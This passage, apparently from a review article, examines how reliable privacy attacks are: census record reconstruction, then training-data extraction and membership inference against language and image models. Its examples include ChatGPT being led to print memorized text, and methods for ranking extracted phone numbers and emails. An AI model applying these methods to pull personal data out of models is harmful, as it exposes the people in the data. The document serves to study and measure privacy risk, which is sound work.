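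The top row of the table shows a weakness in the critics' comparison. If the Bureau had published everybody's true block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, an attacker with the commercial list would have reached a precision of 49.4%, only 3.5 percentage points better than the guess. The national average cannot show that releasing the tables was harmless, because it makes even releasing the confidential file look nearly harmless. It mostly measures how accurate the list of names is and how similar neighbours are.

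### The people a good guess gets wrong

Abowd and colleagues therefore turned to people whose neighbours reveal little about them. They selected the 3.4 million people who lived on blocks where only one reconstruction fits the published tables, who were the only person on the block of their sex and age band, and whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common on the block. Since only one record on the block has their sex and age band, the attack never has to choose between matching records.

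With the high-quality list, the attack linked 2.418 million of these people to a record and got the race and ethnicity right for 2.301 million, a precision of 95.2%. That precision is more informative than its margin over the critics' guess, which must score zero here because it assigns the majority's race to people the researchers selected for differing from the majority.

One example is a Montana resident, living in a block of 15 people, who reported four races (White, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander) and no Hispanic ethnicity. About 88% of Montanans were non-Hispanic White, and nobody else in the state had the same combination of block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. Without that person's form, an attacker could not have guessed the combination from the tables. However, the 95.2% is an average for the whole group. Bureau staff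 were more likely to swap households like this one, so the chance of a correct answer for this person may be lower.

The phrase "3.4 million people with 95% accuracy" also overstates the reach of the attack. About 29% of the group had no record to link to, so the attack correctly exposed about two-thirds of them. Swapping probably explains many of the missing links. When the Bureau swapped a household with another of the same size, the new residents would often have differed in sex and age, so an attacker searching for the original resident would have found no match. A missing link harms the attacker less than a false one, because the attacker knows there is nothing to use.

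The commercial list did just as well, with 560,000 of 587,000 links correct, but only after the researchers had used confidential data to clean it. They needed each person's census answers to tell who matched the majority and who did not, so they could use only the 106 million commercial records, out of 287 million, that had the right person in the right block. An attacker in 2011 would have had all 287 million and no way to remove the bad ones. With the full list, even people's true answers reached a precision of only 49.4%, so the attacker's precision for this vulnerable group would have been well below 95%, though these figures aren't enough to determine how far below.

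Sorting people by their true answers may also make the high-quality result look better than it is. Suppose the Bureau swaps a 34-year-old White woman out of a mostly White block and happens to swap in an Asian woman in the same age band. An attacker would wrongly conclude that the White woman is Asian. But her true race matches the block's majority, so she is outside the group, and the mistake would not lower the 95%. An outsider, who doesn't know the true answers, has to pick targets by reconstructed race and would sometimes make this mistake. Such cases are probably uncommon, because the woman swapped in has to match on sex and age band by chance.

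Abowd and colleagues also left names out of both the attack and the guesses. That keeps the comparison fair, but it makes the attack's advantage over a sensible guesser look larger than it would be in practice. Someone with a list of names can often guess ethnicity from a surname, and would not assume that the only Nguyen on a mostly White block is White. By the leave-one-out test, such a guess still would not count as a disclosure, since it does not depend on the person's census form.

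None of this gives an outsider the 95% figure. An attacker in 2011 could have shown that only one answer fitted a block, and that a given record was the only one there for its sex and age band, but could not have calculated how often the linked name was right. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that a data holder can help an attacker by publishing accuracy statistics, and that the Bureau did so by releasing theirs. Anyone who repeats the reconstruction with a good enough list now knows roughly how far to trust the result.

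### Ranking records by how often they come back

Solution variability gives a yes or no answer for a block, and for most Americans in 2010 the answer was no. Dick and colleagues rank individual records by how often they recur across 100 runs of their program, which works even where many sets of records fit the published tables. Each run starts from a random set of records and adjusts it until its totals come close to the published ones.

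The researchers had no access to real census answers, so they checked their reconstructions against an artificial file of 312 million records the Census Bureau had built to resemble the 2010 census. They attacked 50 tracts, one per state, and 300 blocks. In the tract experiment that left out which block people lived in, more than 90% of the top-ranked records were in the file, even when the list was half as long as the number of distinct records in the tract.

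To answer the demand for a control group, the researchers also split each place's records in half at random and attacked one half. They ranked the records in the other half by how common they were and used that ranking as a baseline guess, which assumes unrealistically detailed knowledge of the local population. From a random start, the attack did better than guesses based on the county, the state or the nation, but worse than this baseline. When the attack started from the same half of the records that the baseline used, it did better than the baseline, so the published totals had added information that knowledge of the neighbourhood did not supply.

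An unusually large number of records in the artificial file appeared exactly five times, which helped the guesser. The chance that all five copies of a record land in the same half is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16, so the guesser's half will contain a match about 94% of the time. For such reasons, Dick and colleagues ask readers to look at the gap between attack and guess, and to put less weight on the match rates.

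The researchers acknowledge that their ranking is also not calibrated. With calibrated scores, nine in ten records scored at 90% would be real. The ranking only orders the records, so the attacker would need the confidential file to learn whether 95% or 60% of the top thousand are real.

The objection from Sánchez and colleagues, that the ranking favours records many people share, has strong figures behind it. The correlation between the number of people who shared a record and its frequency in the reconstructions was between 0.71 and 0.99, and in every setting the commonest record in the file came first. At the block level only about 10% of the people in the file had a record that nobody else shared. (The sample exaggerates the crowding, since Dick and colleagues had deliberately included the largest block in each state, and larger blocks have larger crowds.)

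Part of the correlation arises because the ranking adds up copies across all the runs. If every run has one row per resident, a record that ten neighbours share scores 1,000 over 100 runs when it is reconstructed correctly each time, while a unique record reconstructed just as reliably scores 100. The unique record ranks far lower even though the evidence that it exists is equally good. Sánchez and colleagues are right that this ranking does not lead an attacker to the people most at risk, but another way of measuring repetition might.

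To test whether the attack could find rare people, they took records that appeared only once, twice or three times in the reconstructions and found that almost none were equally rare in the real file. If they counted over all 100 runs, as their description suggests, they tested the wrong records. A record that is unique in the real file and reliably recovered would appear about 100 times, and a record that appears once is probably an error.

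They add that the Bureau aimed its swapping at unique records, and infer that a reconstructed unique record is more likely to be swapped than original. The Bureau's own figures contradict this. Even in blocks of fewer than ten people, 74% of the records in the swapped file agreed with real answers, as did 95% among the linked people in the vulnerable group. Unique records were more likely to be swapped than common ones, but most were not swapped.

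The rebuttal covers only the census experiments, in which a record has few characteristics and many people can share all of them. Dick and colleagues also attacked data from the American Community Survey, a yearly questionnaire on topics including income, citizenship and disability. Those records have 16 to 21 characteristics, so fewer people should have identical ones. With every total that combines three characteristics, the program's match rate stayed well above 80% down to the end of the list. But the survey covers only a sample of the population, as Sánchez and colleagues point out. An attacker who recovers a real record that fits a neighbour's age, education and marital status may have found somebody else, unless the attacker already knows that the neighbour took part.

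## Can a model's own confidence separate memorized text from invented text?

A reconstructed census record has to fit the published tables, and in many small blocks only one set of records does. Text from a language model has no such constraint, so if a chatbot signs an email "Ruth Calloway, 555-0142", no published total rules out 555-0143. But the attacker may be able to see the model's probabilities. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, so a memorized number should score higher than an invented one. Researchers have been testing how far this holds since 2018, mostly on models whose training data they could look up.

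### One number out of a billion

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. They then used the model to score each of the billion nine-digit numbers that could have ended the sentence, and the number they had added ranked first.

| Number | Log-perplexity | Probability compared with the planted number |
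|---|---|---|
| 281265017 (planted) | 14.63 | 1 |
| 281265117 | 18.56 | 1/15 |
| 281265011 | 19.01 | 1/21 |
| 286265117 | 20.65 | 1/65 |

Log-perplexity is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability, so a lower value means a likelier number, and each extra point halves the probability. The researchers then turned the secret's place in the list into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank

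R is the number of possible secrets, here a billion, and log₂ R is about 30. A secret ranked first has an exposure of 30, one ranked thousandth has 20, and one in the middle of the list has 1. Someone guessing without the model would need half a billion tries on average, while someone working down the model's list needs only as many tries as the secret's rank. Exposure also gives a false positive rate, since about one random number in a million has an exposure of at least 20.

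Only someone who already knows the secret can look up its rank, so exposure is a tool for developers. An attacker sees only the ranked list, and some candidate always ranks first, whether or not the model memorized it. If the researchers had trained the model on the news without the planted sentence, some other number would have ranked first.

The attacker can still judge how far the top-scoring number is ahead of the others. Carlini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores of all the numbers and used it to estimate how unusual the top one was. This exposure estimate can exceed 30, so it separates a number that barely leads from one far ahead of what the curve predicts. In models with about a billion possible secrets, extraction always worked when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. An attacker could also fit the curve, since it requires no training data. But the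 curve describes random digits, and a sequence such as 123456789 may stand out only because it is easy to guess.

The researchers also looked for secrets they had not planted. They trained a separate model on the email of each of several Enron employees who had sent social security or credit card numbers, and could extract three of ten such numbers. The result was more reassuring for Google's Smart Compose, a much larger model that suggests endings for sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Even a random phrase that the researchers had planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in the top thousandth of possible phrases, with a great many still ranked above it.

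### A high score needs something to compare it with

In those experiments the researchers knew what the secret would look like. Two years later, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, studied the harder case in which the attacker doesn't know what to look for. They used three methods of starting the text to generate 600,000 passages from GPT-2, a model OpenAI had trained on web pages, and then tried to separate the memorized passages from the rest.

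Picking the passages with the lowest perplexity worked badly because GPT-2 also gave high probability to repetitive text ("I love you. I love you...") and to sequences anybody could continue, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The researchers therefore looked for passages to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than a second measure would suggest. One such measure was the probability under a smaller version of GPT-2, which has less room to memorize rare text. Another was the passage's size after ordinary compression, which shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing. A passage that compresses poorly but has a high probability under GPT-2 is a good candidate for memorized text.

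For each combination of score and generation method, the researchers took 100 candidates from the top 1,000 and counted how many GPT-2 had memorized. These are three of the six scores:

| Score | Passages started from nothing | Passages with a more random start | Passages started from snippets of web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with a smaller GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
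| Compared with a compression program | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Across all 18 combinations, 604 of the 1,800 candidates, or 33.5%, were memorized. One of four researchers searched the web for an exact match to each candidate, and OpenAI then compared the matches with GPT-2's training data. An attacker could have done the web search, but only OpenAI could check the training data. GPT-2 also produced several web addresses that led to live pages, but the researchers left them out of the count because they couldn't find where the model had seen them.

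The most precise score, comparison with a compression program, was a poor choice for finding private data. It mostly turned up news headlines, licences and forum boilerplate, and found only one random-looking string of the kind that might be a key or an identifier. The two comparisons with smaller versions of GPT-2 were less precise but found 13 and 10 such strings. Of the 604 memorized passages, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details.

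### Which guess is best

An attacker who already has part of a document has an easier problem, because all the candidates are versions of the same missing text. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this on 1,000 passages from The Pile that each occur there only once. They gave GPT-Neo-1.3B the first 50 tokens of a passage, had it write 20 continuations, and used a score to choose one. The chosen continuation counted as correct only if all 50 of its tokens matched the original.

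Choosing by plain likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the continuation, was correct for 50.8% of passages. Al Sahili and colleagues also tried ten more elaborate scores, several of them designed specifically for language models. The best reached 51.0%. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the best score beat likelihood by 0.2 percentage points, or about 30 passages.

Model size mattered far more than the choice of score. With likelihood alone, the share of correct choices rose from 19.8% for a version of GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters to 70.6% for GPT-J, with six billion. The best score added at most half a percentage point in each of the eight models.

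If a model has memorized a passage, the true continuation is usually also the one it finds likeliest, so plain likelihood is enough to pick it out. If it hasn't, the true continuation is probably not among the 20 candidates, so no score can select it. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports results that fit this explanation. One experiment used the same model and benchmark but searched directly for the most probable continuation, keeping one or more partial versions as the text grew. It got 37.0% right with one version, 50.6% with two and 51.3% with five, and more than five brought no improvement. Two different methods therefore levelled off at about 51%, which suggests that the limit comes from what the model memorized and how much of it a short opening can draw out, and that better ranking of candidates would not raise it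 much.

A score can therefore often settle which guess is best. The attacker is left with 1,000 best guesses, of which about 490 are wrong.

### Whether the best guess is right

In a second step, Al Sahili and colleagues scored the 1,000 best guesses against one another and accepted only those above a cut-off. They measured each score's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct guess scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.

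Elaborate scores helped more here than in the ranking. The best one compares the probability of a continuation with and without the genuine opening before it. A memorized sentence should depend more heavily on its opening than an ordinary sentence, which could follow many openings. This score's AUROC was 87.9% to 91.0%, depending on how the researchers had generated the guesses, compared with 82.6% to 88.4% for plain likelihood.

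An AUROC of 88% sounds close to an answer, but it covers every possible cut-off and an attacker has to choose one. Applied to 1,000 best guesses of which 510 are right, the best score would give these results:

| Cut-off | Right guesses accepted | Wrong guesses accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 510 | 490 | 51% |
| Loose, keeps 95% of the right guesses | 485 | 206 | 70% |
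| Strict, lets through 5% of the wrong guesses | 209 | 25 | 89% |

With the strict cut-off, the attacker gets a mostly reliable list but loses three-fifths of the memorized passages that the model had reproduced. Plain likelihood would have accepted 190 correct guesses at the same false positive rate, 19 fewer than the better score.

Yu and colleagues measured the same trade-off by working down a list of guesses, from most to least confident, until they had made 100 mistakes. They had found about 320 correct passages by then, a precision of 76%. (They call this figure recall, but it is the share of accepted guesses that were correct.) Al Sahili and colleagues object that an attacker can't stop at the hundredth mistake without knowing which guesses are mistakes. The cut-offs in the table above have the same weakness, because setting a cut-off that accepts 5% of wrong guesses requires a set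 of guesses already known to be wrong.

An attacker also has to choose a score. ReCaLL had done very well on a popular test of whether a model had seen whole documents, but on this task it reached an AUROC of only about 69% with the strongest generation method, and another recent score reached 56%. An attacker who relied on published rankings could have ended up with a filter little better than chance and had no sign that it was weak.

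Al Sahili and colleagues got the best result by combining all the scores. They trained a classifier on 80% of the guesses, labelled right or wrong, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Its AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 87.3% for the best single score, and it classified 80.0% of guesses correctly. They concede that the method has limited practical use because an attacker rarely has enough labelled guesses from the right source to train it.

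The test also favors the attacker. The benchmark's makers chose passages that are fairly easy to extract, and Al Sahili and colleagues expect more false positives in real use. The attacker starts with 50 genuine tokens of each target document, which may be realistic for someone who holds part of a leaked file, but a stranger trying to extract phone numbers would not have those tokens.

### Phone numbers, with and without the surrounding email

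Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, and companies use it to adapt open models to their own documents. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on 14,500 general Enron emails and 2,000 that contained a phone number. Half of the 2,000 appeared once in the training set, and the rest appeared two to five times. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and took the model's most likely continuation.

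| Share of numbers right, by how often the email appeared in training | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Plain likelihood separated the right numbers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.906 for Llama and 0.913 for Qwen. The score that had done best on ordinary passages was slightly better on Qwen (0.927) and worse on Llama (0.871). A simple classifier that used only the words reached 0.642, so most of the signal came from the model's probabilities.

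These results are strong, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Taking the mix of repetitions into account, about 47% of Llama's numbers and 64% of Qwen's were right before any filtering. Al Sahili and colleagues don't report how many right numbers the test accepts at a low false positive rate, so an attacker couldn't tell from the 0.91 how precise the test would be on a list where one number in 50 is real.

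The study by Makhlouf and colleagues produced such a list. The attacker saw no probabilities, and only about 2% of the email addresses that GPT-Neo-1.3B printed were real Enron ones. The study repeated an earlier experiment, with the same model and number of prompts, that had reported 245 email addresses. That earlier total appears to count everything that looked like an address, so it is a poor measure of how many people's details had leaked.

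Those real addresses came from prompts that led directly to an address, such as an invitation to send an email. A model almost always continues such a sentence with something in the form of an address, whether or not it exists. Prompts that merely resembled the layout of an email, with no real content, produced 172 real addresses per run from the same model, against 27 from the direct prompts. With the larger GPT-J, these empty layouts produced 374 addresses, nearly as many as the 413 from the opening words of real Enron emails. For phone numbers, however, real text produced 180 per run from GPT-J and the empty layout only 76.

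### How ChatGPT's personal details could be 86% genuine

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report a much higher figure in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They found an input that made the version of ChatGPT then in use abandon its conversational style and print raw text, some of it from its training data. For about $200, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. They knew of no other commercial model on which it worked.

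OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers built a substitute from nine terabytes of public text that other developers had used for training. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched this collection exactly. To choose this threshold, they compared newly written news articles with older training text. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to be safe.

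Researchers then examined 15,000 outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details. Of the outputs that seemed to contain such details, 85.8% contained genuine ones, meaning the same string appeared in the nine-terabyte dataset.

The gap between 86% and the 2% in the Enron experiment has several causes. ChatGPT was a different model in an unusual state, often reciting web pages. Its details were checked against the whole nine terabytes, while Makhlouf and colleagues accepted only Enron values. The 85.8% counts outputs rather than individual strings, so an output with one real address and one invented number could count as genuine. A match also shows only that the string exists on the web, not that a phone number belongs to the person whose name ChatGPT printed beside it.

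The choice of check can double the number of outputs confirmed as memorized. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them on the web, while the nine-terabyte collection contained only 70.

Nasr and colleagues also sorted these outputs with the compression score from the GPT-2 study and describe the result as high-precision. At the lowest cut-off, they report a precision a little above 30%, measured by web search. Accepting all 494 outputs would have given the same figure, so it reflects the base rate and doesn't measure how well the score separates memorized text from invented text.

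The researchers then tested whether ChatGPT would confirm its own output. They took 1,000 of the longest memorized passages, gave the model the beginning of each in an ordinary prompt, and checked whether it completed the last 50 tokens. It did so for only 3.5% of them, so an attacker who treated a failed completion as proof of invention would have discarded nearly all of the genuine text. A sibling model from OpenAI, which was less thoroughly trained to converse, completed 75% of the same passages. Two models are very unlikely to invent the same 50 tokens independently, so agreement between them is good evidence that the text was in data they shared.

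### When the same answer keeps coming back

Image generators are a clear example of how agreement between outputs can be evidence of memorization. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Two pictures made from the same description but different noise should differ, so if they are almost identical, the model is probably reproducing a picture it was trained on.

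*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) tested this on Stable Diffusion. The researchers generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. They flagged an image as memorized if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. Some early matches were false because the similarity measure rated images with large grey backgrounds as alike, and the researchers fixed this by comparing images tile by tile.

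The strictest measure confirmed 94 copies of training images, and inspection by eye added about a dozen. The researchers ranked the flagged images by how closely they agreed with one another and identified 50 memorized images with no false positives. Few results in this field come so close to certainty from the outputs alone. But the researchers had used the training data to choose the captions. They also tried 10,000 of the most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set and extracted none. From Google's Imagen, they recovered three of the 500 most unusual images.

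With text, counting repeats is largely another way of measuring likelihood. If a model prints a phone number with a probability of 0.35, about ten of 30 attempts will contain it. An attacker who can't see the probability can estimate it by counting, but the estimate has the same faults as the probability. Text that repeats for reasons other than memorization will still look memorized, as most of the repeated sequences in the DNA study did. If a service always returns its most likely answer, asking again gives the same answer and no new evidence.

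Repeating a question is most informative when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a company's chatbot has a four-digit code in its context, the text that a model receives along with a user's message. It leaks the true code in one answer out of five and gives a random wrong code in the others. A single answer then has a 20% chance of being right. Two independent answers are both right with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both give the same wrong code with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 / 9,999, or about 0.00006. If two answers agree, the code is therefore about 99.8% likely to be right, even without an outside check.

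Suppose the chatbot also gives the same wrong answer, say 1234, one time in five. Two matching answers are then as likely to be 1234 as the true code. Asking 100 times would not help, because each code would turn up about 20 times. To tell them apart, the attacker would need to know what the chatbot answers when it has not memorized a code. The smaller model and the compression program served this purpose in the GPT-2 study.

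An attacker who keeps only strings that appear more than once can also miss most of the memorized text. In the ChatGPT study, over 93% of the memorized strings appeared only once, and 0.05% appeared ten times or more.

A model is more likely to output text that occurs many times in its training data. Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often each Enron address occurs in The Pile and how many they recovered across all their runs. They recovered three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 (26.9%) of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. For phone numbers, the share recovered rose from 1.4% to 26.3%.

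In the census, records that came back often tended to be shared by many neighbours, which gave each of them some anonymity. But an email address that occurs 50 times usually belongs to one person, whose signature colleagues have copied into every reply, so the repetition makes that person easier to find without giving them any anonymity.

Removing duplicates before training should reduce both effects. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) applied the test for near-identical images to small models trained on data before and after deduplication, and the test flagged a fifth as many images afterwards. Both counts are of candidates, not confirmed cases of memorization.

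### Answers that are partly right

A candidate can be partly memorized and partly invented, and a single score for the whole text may not show which parts are which. In the benchmark of Al Sahili and colleagues, the wrong guesses differed from the original in about 32 of 50 tokens on average, so about 18 tokens were correct and in the right place. That may be useful to someone who wants the gist of a document, but a phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person.

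In the list of nine-digit numbers from *The Secret Sharer*, the secret ranked first. The second and third numbers each differed from it in one digit, and both scored higher than almost a billion others. If the model had memorized the secret less strongly, one of these near-copies could have ranked first, with a score that would still look remarkable next to those of random digits.

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it doesn't show which ones the model was unsure of. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.99 to each of the first six digits of a ten-digit phone number and 0.5 to each of the last four. The whole number then has a probability of about 0.06. A number with a probability of 0.75 for every digit has almost the same overall probability and perplexity. In the first case, the attacker probably has a real area code and exchange followed by four guessed digits, but only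 the per-digit probabilities would reveal this.

A model can join two true passages into a false one when it generates longer text. GPT-2 produced a news story about the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named someone who died in a 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando as the killer. Carlini and colleagues found that the two parts came from unrelated training documents. One of their six scores rates a passage by its most predictable stretch of 50 tokens, so a single memorized stretch is enough to rank a story like this highly. A web search for either half would probably have found a match, even though the accusation was false.

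## Can an attacker know how reliable a membership test is?

An attacker who accepts every candidate scoring above a cut-off needs to know how many non-members also score above it. The model's developer can measure this by running the test on records left out of training. An outsider doesn't know which records were left out, and the strongest tests involve training extra models to make up for this.

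### Models trained with and without the record

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. It relies on a model's loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. Training on a record usually lowers the loss on it, so the attacker estimates what the loss would be with the record in the training data and what it would be without. For a model that labels images, this takes four steps:

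1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's and trains many shadow models on random halves of it, so that about half of the models have seen the record.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives the correct label and converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)). This is the loss on a different scale, on which the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to the models that did not.
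4. The attacker looks up the target model's value for the record and divides the height of the "seen" curve at that point by the height of the "not seen" curve.

The result is the likelihood ratio, which works better than the loss alone, as an invented example shows. The target model assigns a probability of 0.9985 to the correct label of each of two bicycle photographs. This is 6.5 on the converted scale, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1.

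| Photograph | Centre of the "seen" curve | Centre of the "not seen" curve | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from directly overhead | 6 | 3 | 403 |
| Ordinary side view | 6 | 5.8 | 1.1 |

Models that never saw the side view are nearly as confident about it as models that did, so the target's confidence is almost no evidence of membership. The same confidence is strong evidence for the overhead shot, because that image is hard for a model that hasn't seen it. The attacker multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how likely that confidence is if the image was in the training data to how likely it is if it wasn't, just as with t/f for a test with a single cut-off. For the overhead shot, odds of 1 to 99 become about 4 to 1.

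If the shadow models behave like the target, the attacker gets a nearly calibrated score for each record without seeing the training data. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their experiments. Each small image model takes about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them takes roughly a day of computing.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to report how often a test was right on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues examined the simplest test, which accepts a record as a member when the model's loss on it is low, and found it was right about 60% of the time on an image model. The images with the lowest loss should have been the most likely to be members, but only 48% of the lowest 1% were, slightly worse than chance. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. An attacker could therefore use this test to rule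 out some records, but not to confirm that a record was a member.

They also imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. It has the same average accuracy as a useless attack that is right about each person 50.05% of the time. So they judge a test by the share of members it finds while wrongly identifying only one non-member in 1,000, or one in 100,000, as a member.

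| Test | Right on an equal mix | Members found at 1 false positive in 1,000 | Members found at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss, image model | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Older test that commits itself only on unusual records, image model | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA, image model | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| LiRA, small language model | 65.6% | 1.4% | 0.09% |

If 1% of the candidates were in the training data, LiRA would be right in 46% of the cases where it accepted a candidate on the image model with the looser cut-off, and in 96% with the stricter one. On the small language model, the figures would be 12% and 48%. To get these rates, an attacker would need to know where to set the cut-off, and Carlini and colleagues set theirs using the true membership labels.

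### A cut-off borrowed from other models

An attacker has to set the cut-off on shadow models and hope that it carries over to the target. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tests this under conditions generous to the attacker, who can train 256 shadow models with the same design as the target on data from the same source. The intended false positive rate was one in 100,000.

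The attacked image models had the usual protections against overfitting (learning the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers). On one set of these models, the actual false positive rate averaged 33 in 100,000, and its standard deviation across targets was 14 times that average. This suggests that the cut-off worked on most targets but failed badly on a few. Precision averaged 91% at a base rate of 10%. At a base rate of 1%, it averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. An attacker with a single target can't tell whether the cut-off fails on it.

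Repeating the training with different random choices changed which records the test accepted. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable, so an attacker has more reason to trust the order of a list than the cutoff for accepting records.

LiRA also found fewer members when the developer followed ordinary good practice. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 10.3% of the members when the model was overfit, 2.7% when it was not, and 0.5% when the developer had started from a model already trained on other images.

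### Benchmarks that sorted texts by date

Few researchers can afford to train even one large language model, let alone 256, so most turned to tests that need at most one extra model. They then had trouble finding non-members to try the tests on, because developers seldom publish their training data. They often treated Wikipedia articles or books older than the model as likely members and newer ones as certain non-members.

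Texts from different years use different words, so an article about a 2023 hurricane is easy to date without a language model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), trained a simple classifier on which words a text contains, without using the model under attack. On six datasets that other researchers had used to evaluate tests in more than ten papers, the classifier often separated supposed members from non-members better than the published tests did.

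Those papers reported AUROCs of up to about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance, and nobody can say how much of that performance came from memorization. ReCaLL, which did poorly at sorting extracted passages, is one of the tests whose developers relied on such a dataset. An attacker who took an error rate from one of these papers would learn how well the test distinguishes old text from new.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the problem by using The Pile, whose makers had held back a test portion. They tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three of the tests use the same ideas that had helped to sort GPT-2's output. These are their AUROCs on the largest model:

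| Source of the text | Loss alone | Loss compared with a second model | Loss compared with compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| ArXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.521 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 |
| The whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.515 |

Only the code scored above 0.6. Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the low scores. Developers usually train a large model on each document only about once, which leaves a faint trace. The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear, because about a third of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also occur somewhere in the training data.

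A comparison with a second model helps only if that model was trained on similar text but not the same text. Developers all collect as much text from the web as they can, so their training data overlaps, and most of the second models that Duan and colleagues tried worked poorly.

The tests rejected copies of real members in which a tiny fraction of the words had been changed, often more firmly than they rejected true non-members. So if an attacker's candidate has a typo or one wrong digit, a rejection is poor evidence that the original was not in the training data.

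### A strong test at full cost

The tests that failed on The Pile used little compute, so a strong test might have done better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this by training more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and a billion parameters, on up to 50 million web documents each. They attacked the models with LiRA, using 128 shadow models at a time.

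LiRA beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.547 to 0.699 against models trained for one pass over an amount of data matched to their size. Bigger models were not steadily easier to attack. The model with 85 million parameters was the most exposed, and LiRA's AUROC was only 0.553 against the one with about a billion.

Repetition made a much larger difference. These are results for models with 140 million parameters:

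| Documents in the training set | Passes through the data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 1 | 0.573 |
| 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 524,000 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 524,000 | 2 | 0.864 |
| 524,000 | 3 | 0.944 |
| 524,000 | 13 or more | close to 1 |

When a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its own documents over many passes, its case is closer to the bottom of this table than the top. Even then, a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that the test will identify more members with near certainty. At very low false positive rates, it sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

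Individual verdicts were unstable too. Hayes and colleagues attacked 64 models that had each trained on a given document and recorded how likely the test was to recognize it. For a typical document, this probability averaged 0.54 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The test could recognize a document in one model and miss it in another that differed only in its random choices and the rest of its training data.

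### Detecting a record and extracting it

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents, out of about 14 million, that LiRA ranked highest for one model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were members. Half of all the documents were members, so even at the very top of the list, the ranking multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. At a base rate of 1%, the same increase in odds would mean that about 2.4% of such documents were members.

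The researchers then checked whether the model would reproduce any of the 713 documents by giving it the first 50 tokens of each and measuring the probability that it would generate the next 50. The highest probability for any document was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing that text at least once. They found no correlation between a document's membership score and how easy it was to extract.

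LiRA and extraction can succeed on different records because LiRA measures how much a record changed the model, while extraction depends on how probable the text has become. Training might raise a passage's probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which is overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on it, but the passage would still be far too improbable to extract. Conversely, a software licence that appears in thousands of files is easy to extract, but leaving out one of those files would change the model so little that no test could detect whether that file was in the training data.

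The model in this experiment had gone through its data once and could recite none of the 713, so the result doesn't show how membership scores behave among texts that a model has thoroughly memorized. An attacker sorting extracted output is dealing with such texts, because the real candidates are passages the model can reproduce word for word and the false ones are its own mistakes. This difference probably explains why plain likelihood sorted extracted passages well when similar scores were close to useless on The Pile.

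### Tests that see only text

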